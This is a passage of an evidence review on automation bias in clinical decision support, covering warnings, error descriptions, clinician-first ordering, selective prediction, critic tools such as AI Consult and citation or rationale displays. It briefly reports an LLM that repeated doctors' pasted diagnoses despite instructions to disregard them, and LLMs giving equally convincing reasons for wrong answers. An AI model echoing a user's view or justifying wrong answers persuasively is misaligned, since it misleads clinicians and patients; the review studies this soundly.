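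Warnings may also reduce omission errors less than commission errors. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* tested strong warnings about software that marks possible cancers. The warnings reduced false alarms whether cancers were common or rare, but they reduced missed cancers only when cancers were common. Some over-reliance remained in every experiment. People who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and become less willing to report one, and the warnings did not overcome this. In breast screening, where well under 1% of examinations contain a cancer, a warning might therefore spare some women needless tests without finding more cancers.

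A warning is the wrong remedy for clinicians who already reject too much AI advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, found that when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases. A perfectly effective warning could have saved the 82 right answers they gave up, but it would not have corrected the 1,245 wrong answers they kept, and might have added to them. Vicente and Matute cite another experiment in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

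### A description of where the tool fails

Telling clinicians which kinds of cases a tool gets wrong should be more useful than telling them how many it gets wrong, because it gives them a reason to doubt some recommendations and not others. But those kinds of cases have to include enough of the tool's errors, and the tool has to be wrong often enough in them.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, express these two conditions as

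coverage = (errors that fit the description) / (all errors)

error ratio = (errors that fit the description) / (correct answers that fit it)

Suppose a skin tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 20 of them are among 60 images of scarred skin. A warning about scarred skin has a coverage of 40% (20 of the 50 errors) and an error ratio of 0.5, since the tool is wrong on 20 of those images and right on 40. A reviewer who remembers the warning will look harder at those 60 images and could find the 20 errors. The reviewer has no warning about the other 940 images, which contain the remaining 30 errors.

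In an earlier study, teaching people the patterns in an AI's errors helped them classify images with the AI's assistance, but did not help them answer exam questions with an LLM. Stringham and colleagues investigated why and found that the LLM's errors did follow usable patterns. For example, two subjects in which it was wrong at least a third of the time accounted for 37% of its errors on the exam's health questions. But automated methods for finding the patterns gave mixed results, so some people in the earlier study may have learned poor descriptions of them.

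The earlier team had also measured only whether people got the answers right. When Stringham and colleagues asked people to predict whether the LLM would succeed or fail on a question, the teaching had a positive effect, although it still did not improve the accuracy of the final answers. A person can learn that an LLM is weak on a subject and still not know the subject. The study used exam questions rather than patients, but doctors could easily be in the same position. A GP who learns that a tool often misjudges scarred skin, but can't judge it any better, has a good reason to refer the patient to a dermatologist. If the clinic has no dermatologist to refer to, the GP can do little about the problem.

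Better models may be harder to describe in this way. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five weak topics that met the researchers' threshold, and together they covered 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%, so even someone who had learned that pattern perfectly would have had no warning of the other 89%.

A description for clinicians should also list the errors their colleagues tend to let through, because these may not be the tool's most common ones. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how often the second radiologist to read a mammogram corrected an AI that had marked a harmless finding as suspicious. These second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcium deposits, 46% on small ones, and only 21% on benign masses. Masses made up just a tenth of the AI's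 false marks, so a list ordered by frequency would have ranked them low. The study did not test whether telling radiologists about these differences changes what they do.

### A signal on the individual case

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) went further in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* by marking which recommendations were doubtful. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 which they could choose to consult. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

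The ratings came from three LLMs, each of which stated its confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three had also given the advice. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three were completely confident.

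This is the most encouraging result for informing clinicians, but the design can't show which part of the information helped, because one group received the accuracy figure, the ratings and the lights together and the other received none of them. Separating the effect of the figure from that of the case-by-case signal would have taken two more groups, each given one of the two. The results from Schulz's residents make it more likely that most of the benefit came from the signal, although their task was different. A trial registered at the University of California, San Francisco, is designed to vary two ways of presenting an AI's output independently and to include misleading advice in some cases.

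The score also doesn't show how many of the planted errors the physicians caught, or whether they became warier of the sound recommendations too.

Other LLMs may spot errors that researchers insert by hand more easily than errors an LLM makes. Different AI systems can be wrong on the same case, as the primary care comparison showed. If the raters make the same mistake as the adviser, they may show an orange or green light beside it, and a physician who has learned to look for red would have less reason to check. The signal is a second automated review that directs the physician's attention, so its errors also need to be independent of the adviser's.

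### Feedback and training

Clinicians might learn a tool's weaknesses by using it, but only if they can see when it was wrong. In the two experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately and still believed the AI's false labels. This may be partly because the labels influenced the evidence the physicians collected.

In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups of 30 patients, but the physicians gave it more often to those labelled highly sensitive. A typical physician would therefore have seen about 19 recoveries in that group and 14 in the other, so the label seemed right because the physician had acted on it. Participants could have discovered the error by comparing treated patients in the two groups, but they had to work out that comparison themselves. Such errors are even harder for hospital doctors to detect, because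 they learn outcomes late or not at all and can't see what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment.

Telling people directly that the AI was wrong is a different kind of feedback, which Vinas and colleagues did not test. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early became less inclined to follow it, and others in which they avoided it more than they should have. To prevent this effect, Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples in their first experiment. Training that consists mainly of the AI's mistakes could therefore make clinicians trust a good tool too little. Including correct recommendations, at roughly the tool's real rate, would be a sensible precaution.

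*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong advice, along with practice in checking the AI's output against the patient's condition. Such training seems more promising than a lecture on automation bias because clinicians practise the check itself, but it is a proposal rather than a result.

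The limited evidence on general education about AI is discouraging. Such education did not fully protect physicians against AI errors in Qazi's earlier trial, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it. In two others, knowing more about AI either made no difference to clinicians' decisions or was associated with worse ones. Clinicians who already know about AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so this association doesn't show that education caused the worse decisions.

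Knowledge of medicine may matter more than knowledge of AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four real children's records each and, for two of the records, software that suggested whether the child had autism. None of the clinicians had formal education in AI. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time, and those still in training were never right. Judging from the percentages, only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, so this is weak evidence. It is consistent with the results from mammography, where experienced readers were better at resisting wrong suggestions.

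Leroy and colleagues conclude that hospitals should pair the software with training in AI that reduces automation bias. Their results support at least as strongly having a specialist do the review.

### A duty to inform and a way to catch errors

None of these experiments weakens the ethical case for informing clinicians. A doctor who signs for a decision is entitled to know about a fault that the developer or hospital knows about, whether or not it changes the decision. Knowing about it also lets the doctor refuse to use the tool for an unsuitable patient, or answer honestly when a patient asks how reliable it is. Experiments that count accepted and rejected recommendations don't measure these uses.

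Hospitals need evidence that informing clinicians helps them catch errors before relying on it for that purpose, and there is too little such evidence for accuracy figures and general warnings. If a hospital's risk assessment lists "staff briefed" as the protection against a known fault, the hospital is still largely unprotected against it. A specific instruction is more likely to work, particularly if it tells clinicians what to do, such as "the score ignores a missing lactate, so wait for the result". This is still an inference from how the failures happen, so a hospital should test it on its own reviewers.

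Asking staff whether they feel suitably cautious would not show whether being informed helps them catch errors. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust in AI, 41 did so mainly by asking people about it. Schulz's residents would have reported a little more confidence under one label than under the other, but they were no better at finding the AI's mistakes.

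## When, and whether, the reviewer should see the AI's answer

A hospital can also change when clinicians see the AI's answer, without teaching them anything about the tool. Many researchers recommend an independent first assessment, in which clinicians record their own judgement before the software shows its answer. Hospitals have applied the same idea for decades to try to prevent drug errors, by having a second nurse check a dose without help from the first.

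### The independent double check

In an independent double check, the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order before learning what the first nurse found. Two people who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. If the first nurse asks "That's ten milligrams of morphine, isn't it?", the second is more likely to see ten milligrams. Researchers call this a primed check.

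Nurses rarely keep the two checks separate. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, cites observations of 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney, where the written policy explained step by step how to keep the checks independent. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, 36 (about 1%) received an independent one and 3,296 (over 90%) a primed one. Nurses made about as many errors with a double check as without one (72 and 71 per 100 doses), and each check took the second nurse more than six minutes.

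Other studies have found little more. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies, three of which were of good quality. Only one of those three linked double checking to fewer errors, and none of the 13 examined harm to patients. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a difference of one error for about every 1,160 drugs given.

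These results provide little evidence about independent checks, because few of the studies separated them from primed ones. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) tested independent checks in a simulation where 82 nurses gave drugs, some with planted errors. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when they checked alone and 77.7% when two checked independently, which took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

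If two nurses each miss 33.7% of errors independently, both should miss the same error only 11% of the time, so the pair should catch 89%. Some of the planted errors were presumably hard for everyone, which would explain part of why pairs caught fewer than this. Some nurses also checked less carefully when they knew a colleague would check too, which is known as social loafing. This was most evident among nurses with less than five years' experience, who caught 73% of errors alone and 67% in pairs, though that difference could be due to chance. More experienced nurses caught 63% alone and 83% in pairs.

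A clinician who reads the AI's recommendation before looking at the patient is primed by it. Software can prevent this more reliably than a ward policy, because it can hide the recommendation until the clinician has entered an answer. But it can't make the clinician think about that answer. A hurried doctor can enter any diagnosis to get to the AI's, and a doctor who knows an AI recommendation will follow may look less carefully, as the junior nurses did.

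### Four possible orders

Suppose a doctor is treating a child with a fever and a cough. The AI could suggest pneumonia before the doctor has examined the child, or only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis. It could instead check the doctor's plan and flag an antibiotic dose that looks wrong. Or it could offer a diagnosis when its confidence is high and otherwise leave the decision to the doctor.

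| Order | Steps | Cost in time | Benefit it can lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI first | The AI answers, the clinician examines the case, then accepts or changes the answer | Little beyond the examination itself | The clinician's independent view, which might have exposed an AI error |
| Clinician first | The clinician records an answer, sees the AI's, then keeps or revises the first answer | From nothing measurable to about 90 seconds a case | Right advice that clinicians reject because they have already committed themselves |
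| AI as critic | The clinician enters findings and a plan, the AI raises an alert if it finds a problem, and the clinician responds | From almost nothing to more than three minutes a visit | Errors the AI doesn't notice, and sound alerts that clinicians ignore |
| AI silent on doubtful cases | The AI answers only when it passes a test of confidence, and the clinician decides the rest alone | Extra thought on the withheld cases, which nobody has timed | Right answers that the AI withholds |

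The times come from the experiments described below, which used different tasks, so they can't rank the four orders by speed.

### When the AI breaks down

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helps people notice that the AI is getting worse. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 resident doctors and 11 experienced physicians.

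Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from what appeared to be an AI. The researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation, but had actually chosen its answers themselves. These were right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

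Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half listened to the sound, classified it and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer, could replay the sound, and classified it again.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it, so the review failed one of the two tests of success in every block.

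Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, where the AI was wrong about every sound, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of this first group had not become less accurate, but each time they switched to the AI's answer they gave up a right one.

Few participants realised that the AI was failing. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted after the experiment, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

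Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, although those answers were as good as before. The advertised accuracy of 96% may have contributed, because participants who kept disagreeing with the AI had reason to suspect their own hearing. The researchers offer this explanation tentatively, and they did not test a different accuracy figure.

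The result is stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm. The gap in the last block was little more than one heart sound in ten. A simple comparison of the published averages, using their standard deviations, gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points, so the true difference in that block could be zero. Schlicker and colleagues did find that the groups' results changed differently across the four blocks, but that is a weaker finding than the two percentages suggest.

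The experiment's design also limits what hospitals can learn from it. The blocks always came in the same order, so participants may have been tired by the last one. The mismatched traces appeared only in the block where the AI was always wrong, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the mismatches from the effect of the wrong answers. Participants couldn't examine a patient or consult other tests. A real fault would probably be subtler than ten wrong answers in a row, which makes it even more worrying that most participants didn't notice this one.

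### The case for judging first

Earlier experiments were more favourable to having people answer before seeing the AI's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) summarises several in which members of the public made predictions or decisions with an AI's help. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who had to answer first relied less on wrong advice. Green and Chen found a marginal gain in accuracy, and an earlier study by Fogliato found no difference. Making people request the AI's answer or wait for it to load also reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but decisions took longer.

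A more recent experiment outside medicine supports the same idea. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before seeing an AI's recommendation, after seeing it, or without AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading, and the trainees who judged first were less susceptible to the misleading ones. That group also had a separate stage for reviewing its answers, which may have contributed to the effect.

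Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters when specialists doing their usual work see the AI's findings. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their first answers and found the AI less useful.

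The radiologists who judged first became less responsive to all of the AI's advice and no better at telling good advice from bad, so their reliance on it wasn't calibrated. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answer first should have gained a lot by agreeing with it more. They gained only slightly, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. Judging first took no longer, which surprised the researchers. The order made little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life.

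The formula for final accuracy shows when an order like this is worthwhile. Suppose judging first raises wrong-advice accuracy (w) by 10 percentage points, because clinicians keep more of their own right answers, and lowers right-advice accuracy (c) by 2 points, because they reject more good advice. If the AI is right in a proportion p of cases, judging first improves the result only when

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 2

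which is true when p is below 10/12, or about 83%. With a more accurate AI, the same change in behaviour would cost more right answers than it saved, although it could still be worthwhile if the saved answers mattered more to patients. These figures are invented, and no experiment has measured both changes precisely enough to give a hospital its own threshold.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing doctors an AI's opinion before they gave their own with showing it afterwards. The 70 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI, a customised version of GPT-4, could then summarise where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

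Doctors who assessed each case before seeing the AI's opinion scored 75% with conventional resources such as reference websites, and 82% after consulting the AI. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score most likely to affect a patient. Doctors who assessed the case first took 57 seconds longer per case, which could also be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

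This trial was a poor test of safety. The AI working alone averaged 87%, so any arrangement that made doctors follow it more would probably have raised their scores, and the researchers planted no errors to see who would catch them. When doctors answered first, the researchers could see what the AI changed. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted it and fell in 12. A hospital that records the doctor's answers before and after consulting the AI can calculate adoption and retention rates from ordinary work, but if the doctor sees the AI's answer first, the hospital has only the final answer.

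Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor can influence the AI. Doctors who went first pasted their own answers into the system together with the case, and the AI was supposed to disregard them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An LLM that repeats the doctor's suspicions looks like a second opinion but provides little independent evidence. Developers can avoid this by having the software generate its answer from the case alone and hide it until the doctor has finished.

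In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically said they already form their own ideas first and then use an LLM to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." These are self-reports, though, and Schlicker's participants may also have believed that they weren't being persuaded.

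Together, these experiments give a hospital a reason to try having clinicians judge each case before they see the AI's answer, when the clinicians are good at the task and the tool is often wrong. This reason is weaker when the tool clearly outperforms them, because clinicians who have committed to an answer tend to keep it. The dermatologists described earlier, for example, accepted only a tenth of the advice that would have corrected them.

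### Withholding doubtful answers

To reduce any harm from wrong advice, a tool could withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, which developers call selective prediction. They usually estimate its benefit by assuming that clinicians who receive no answer will perform as they would have without the AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They used the same three causes of respiratory failure as Jabbour's earlier trial, and a patient could have more than one. Each of 259 clinicians treated three written cases without AI and then six with it. The AI showed some clinicians all of its predictions. For the others, it withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

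The table shows clinicians' treatment decisions for the conditions on which the AI's prediction was wrong, or would have been withheld.

| What the clinician saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points of accuracy that clinicians had lost. It stopped the AI from prompting unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as they did when they saw wrong predictions. In respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may be the more dangerous mistake, because delaying antibiotics can harm a patient with pneumonia.

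Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood a withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen came to mind more easily. If the AI shows that heart failure is likely and withholds its prediction for pneumonia, the doctor has one diagnosis to consider and may not look for another.

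An earlier study, in wildlife conservation, found that deferral reduced the harm from wrong advice when the AI showed either its whole answer or none of it. This suggests hiding all three predictions whenever one is doubtful, though nobody has tried that with these cases. Training might also help. When the AI deferred, the rate of missed treatments rose 2 percentage points above baseline among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, and 13 points among those who hadn't. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the reason.

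The experiment favored selective prediction in one respect, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the predictions they withheld were right. A real tool must rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it will show some confident mistakes and withhold some answers that would have helped.

### Marking the spot and keeping the record

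How the AI's answer is presented, and what happens to it afterwards, may affect how readily clinicians disagree with it. In one experiment, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each image normal or abnormal and was wrong about 12 of them. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had realised the AI was a sham.

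The AI labelled four of the cancer cases normal. The radiologists missed these cancers 2.7% of the time without AI, 33.0% when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and 26.7% when they believed the hospital would delete it. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. For eight healthy patients whom the AI labelled abnormal, the radiologists ordered unnecessary scans 86.0% of the time when they believed the result would be kept and 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted, a statistically significant difference. Radiologists may find it harder to disagree with an AI when a lawyer could later read its result.

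In the last session, the AI also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it called an image abnormal, and its result stayed in the file. Radiologists then missed the four cancers 20.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% without boxes. The improvement is surprising because the AI had called those four images normal and drawn no boxes on them. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice may also explain the improvement, because the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same images three times.

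Each of these percentages for missed cancers comes from only 20 readings, because five radiologists each read four such cases. Marking the suspicious area is still sensible, since it shows a reviewer what to check. Deleting the AI's output is harder to recommend on this evidence, because a hospital needs a record of that output to investigate the tool's mistakes.

### The AI as a critic

In the remaining order, the AI checks the clinician's work. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case seen by Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi. Clinical officers see patients on their own after three years of training. After software had double-checked her work, Njeri heard an abnormal sound in a baby's heart. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

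The software, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. It runs GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, the software checks what the clinician has entered so far. It shows a green tick if it finds no concern, and a yellow bell, which the clinician can ignore, if it finds a moderate one. If it finds a serious concern, it shows a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

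*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision support tool. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. During the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers saw only the notes, which were longer in the AI group, so some of the improvement may have been in what clinicians wrote down.

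The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 3.4 extra minutes a visit, the tool prevented one diagnostic error and at least one treatment error for roughly every extra hour of clinicians' time.

Clinicians at first ignored many of the alerts, and in the first month they left serious concerns unresolved nearly as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then coached its clinicians, appointed a champion at each clinic and told people how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Early tests also showed that an alert came too late if it arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy, because the clinician had already explained the treatment and found it awkward to go back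 on it.

A critic can also cause omission errors, because clinicians may take the absence of a warning as approval. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where its last verdict on the treatment was green. The verdicts were informative, since the rates after red were much higher, at 46.2% and 68.1%, but a clinician who relied on a green verdict would still often miss an error.

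A trial later in 2025 tested mainly whether the tool prevented treatment failure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have helped slightly or not at all. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a small benefit hard to detect.

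Expert reviewers judged the AI group's notes to be better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so a critic does not have to slow clinicians down as much as it did in the first study.

An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6%. Since so few of the alerts were unsound, most of these unjustified responses were probably under-reliance on the AI. About 4% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, though, so if a hospital pressed its clinicians to obey every red alert, they would sometimes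 follow bad advice.

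## How explanations, sources and confidence signals affect review

A clinician who can see why the software raised an alert might be able to act on the sound alerts and dismiss the rest, so developers often support a recommendation with a highlighted area, a written reason, a source or a confidence score. These additions can help a reviewer find a mistake, but in several experiments they made people follow the AI more even when it was wrong.

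### What a reviewer can check

| Addition | What it shows | What a reviewer can check | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map or box | The parts of an image that most influenced the AI | Whether anything abnormal is at that spot | Why the AI gave it that name, and anything it missed elsewhere |
| Similar past cases | Earlier images with a known diagnosis | Whether they really resemble this patient's | Equally similar images with a different diagnosis, if the tool leaves them out |
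| Written rationale | Findings and reasoning in support of the answer | Whether the patient has those findings and the conclusion follows | Whether the AI reached its answer that way |
| Citation | A passage from a guideline, textbook or article | Whether the passage establishes the answer for this patient | Better evidence that the search did not find |
| Confidence score | The AI's estimate of the chance that it is right | Nothing at the bedside, though a hospital can check whether answers scored at 90% are right 90% of the time | Which of those answers are wrong |

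An explanation should help a reviewer catch errors if checking it is easier than solving the case, and if it usually looks different when the AI is wrong.

Suppose a tool recommends halving a drug dose because the patient's kidneys are failing, and shows the blood result it used. A doctor can compare that number with the laboratory report in seconds, much faster than working out the dose from scratch. If the software used an old result, the doctor can see the mismatch. Now suppose a tool calls a mole a melanoma because its border is irregular. Judging whether the border is irregular enough to matter is a large part of the diagnosis, and an LLM can give the same explanation for a harmless mole.

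A formula shows why the explanation has to look different when the AI is wrong:

odds that the AI is right after a convincing explanation = odds before × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation / share of wrong answers with one)

If wrong answers come with convincing explanations as often as right ones do, the reviewer can't use a convincing explanation to judge whether an answer is right.

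### Citations and the CORA study

A citation should be relatively easy to check, because the reviewer only has to read a passage and compare it with the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians use citations from CORA, which answers dermatology questions. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, and searches again if the results look insufficient. It then gives the ten most relevant passages to an LLM, which picks an answer and lists the passages it used.

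Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer to each question and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answers. The researchers hid the source titles so that nobody would trust a passage because of where it came from.

Over the 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The table covers all 736 decisions. Chanda and colleagues report the four rows in which only the physician or only CORA was right, and the other two are calculated from their totals.

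| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Did a citation seem to support CORA? | Decisions | Right in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 121 | 93 (76.9%) |
| Wrong | Right | No | 50 | 17 (34.0%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes or no | 44 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Yes or no | 473 | 467 (98.7%) |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |
| Right | Wrong | No | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |

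When CORA was wrong, physicians kept 92% of their right answers if no citation seemed to support its answer, but only 34.8% if one did.

The retention rate covers only the last two rows, where CORA contradicted a right answer. Physicians changed 15 right answers to wrong ones in one row and 2 in the other, for a total of 17 out of 48. The total of 23 includes every right answer that became wrong, regardless of CORA's answer. The other six must therefore come from the 473 decisions in which CORA agreed with the physician. In those six, something in the cited passages may have made the physician doubt the right answer, or the physician may have chosen the wrong option by mistake.

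CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but not as well as CORA alone. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians' accuracy fell from 52% unaided to 34% with CORA. This 18-point drop is larger than the 11-point drop among clinicians using Jabbour's biased model.

The citations gave some indication of whether CORA's answers were right. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the published percentages imply that most raters saw support for 143 of CORA's 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%). Apparent support therefore raised the chance that an answer was right from 87.5% to 92.9%. A lack of support was more useful to reviewers because it lowered that chance further, to 65.8%.

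In 144 cases, a supported answer from CORA conflicted with the physician's and one of the two was right. CORA was right in 121 of them. Switching to CORA's answer every time would have produced 20 more right answers than the physicians achieved, but it would also have meant accepting all 23 of CORA's errors.

A cited passage can be on the right topic without supporting the answer. Suppose an LLM is asked how to treat acne in a pregnant woman and answers doxycycline, citing a guideline that recommends the drug for acne. The quotation is accurate, but doctors avoid doxycycline in pregnancy, and the passage does not cover pregnant patients. A reviewer will notice the problem only if they already know about this exception or look for it.

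This study can't show that the citations caused physicians to give up right answers. The physicians rated each passage after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages more generously. The two groups are also small, at 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals for the retention rates run from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it, so the true gap could be much narrower or wider than 57 points.

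The study also cannot show how much the citations contributed to the overall gain, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. Searching the sources raised the LLM's own accuracy by only 1.4 points on the question bank from which the researchers drew their sample, so physicians may have gained mostly from the LLM's answer. In another experiment, cited by Chanda and colleagues, even randomly chosen citations increased people's stated trust in an LLM's answers.

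### Written rationales

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to choose drugs for 15 written cases. For each case, a student divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw ChatGPT-4o's recommendation, and divided the points again. Only half of the students also saw ChatGPT's medical reasoning, which isolated the effect of the explanation. A student's accuracy was the share of points they put on the right drug. ChatGPT was right in 73% of cases.

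When ChatGPT was right, accuracy was 93.7% among students who saw its reasoning and 87.4% among those who did not. When it was wrong, accuracy was lower with the reasoning (9.4%) than without it (14.3%). This difference was larger among students who had favoured the right drug before seeing the wrong recommendation. Those who saw the reasoning ended up giving the right drug 21.3% of their points, compared with 35.7% among those who did not.

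If these effects stayed the same for other tools, an explanation would raise average accuracy whenever

p × 6.3 > (1 − p) × 4.9

where p is the AI's accuracy. That holds when p is above about 44%. Most tools that a hospital would consider are more accurate than that, so explanations like these would usually raise average accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to catch. Khanna and colleagues argue that LLMs write equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers. Their mathematical model assumes this, and the students' behaviour is consistent with it.

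Half of the students in each group saw a single recommendation. The others saw ChatGPT's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%.

| What students saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One recommendation with reasoning | 95.6% | 7.3% |
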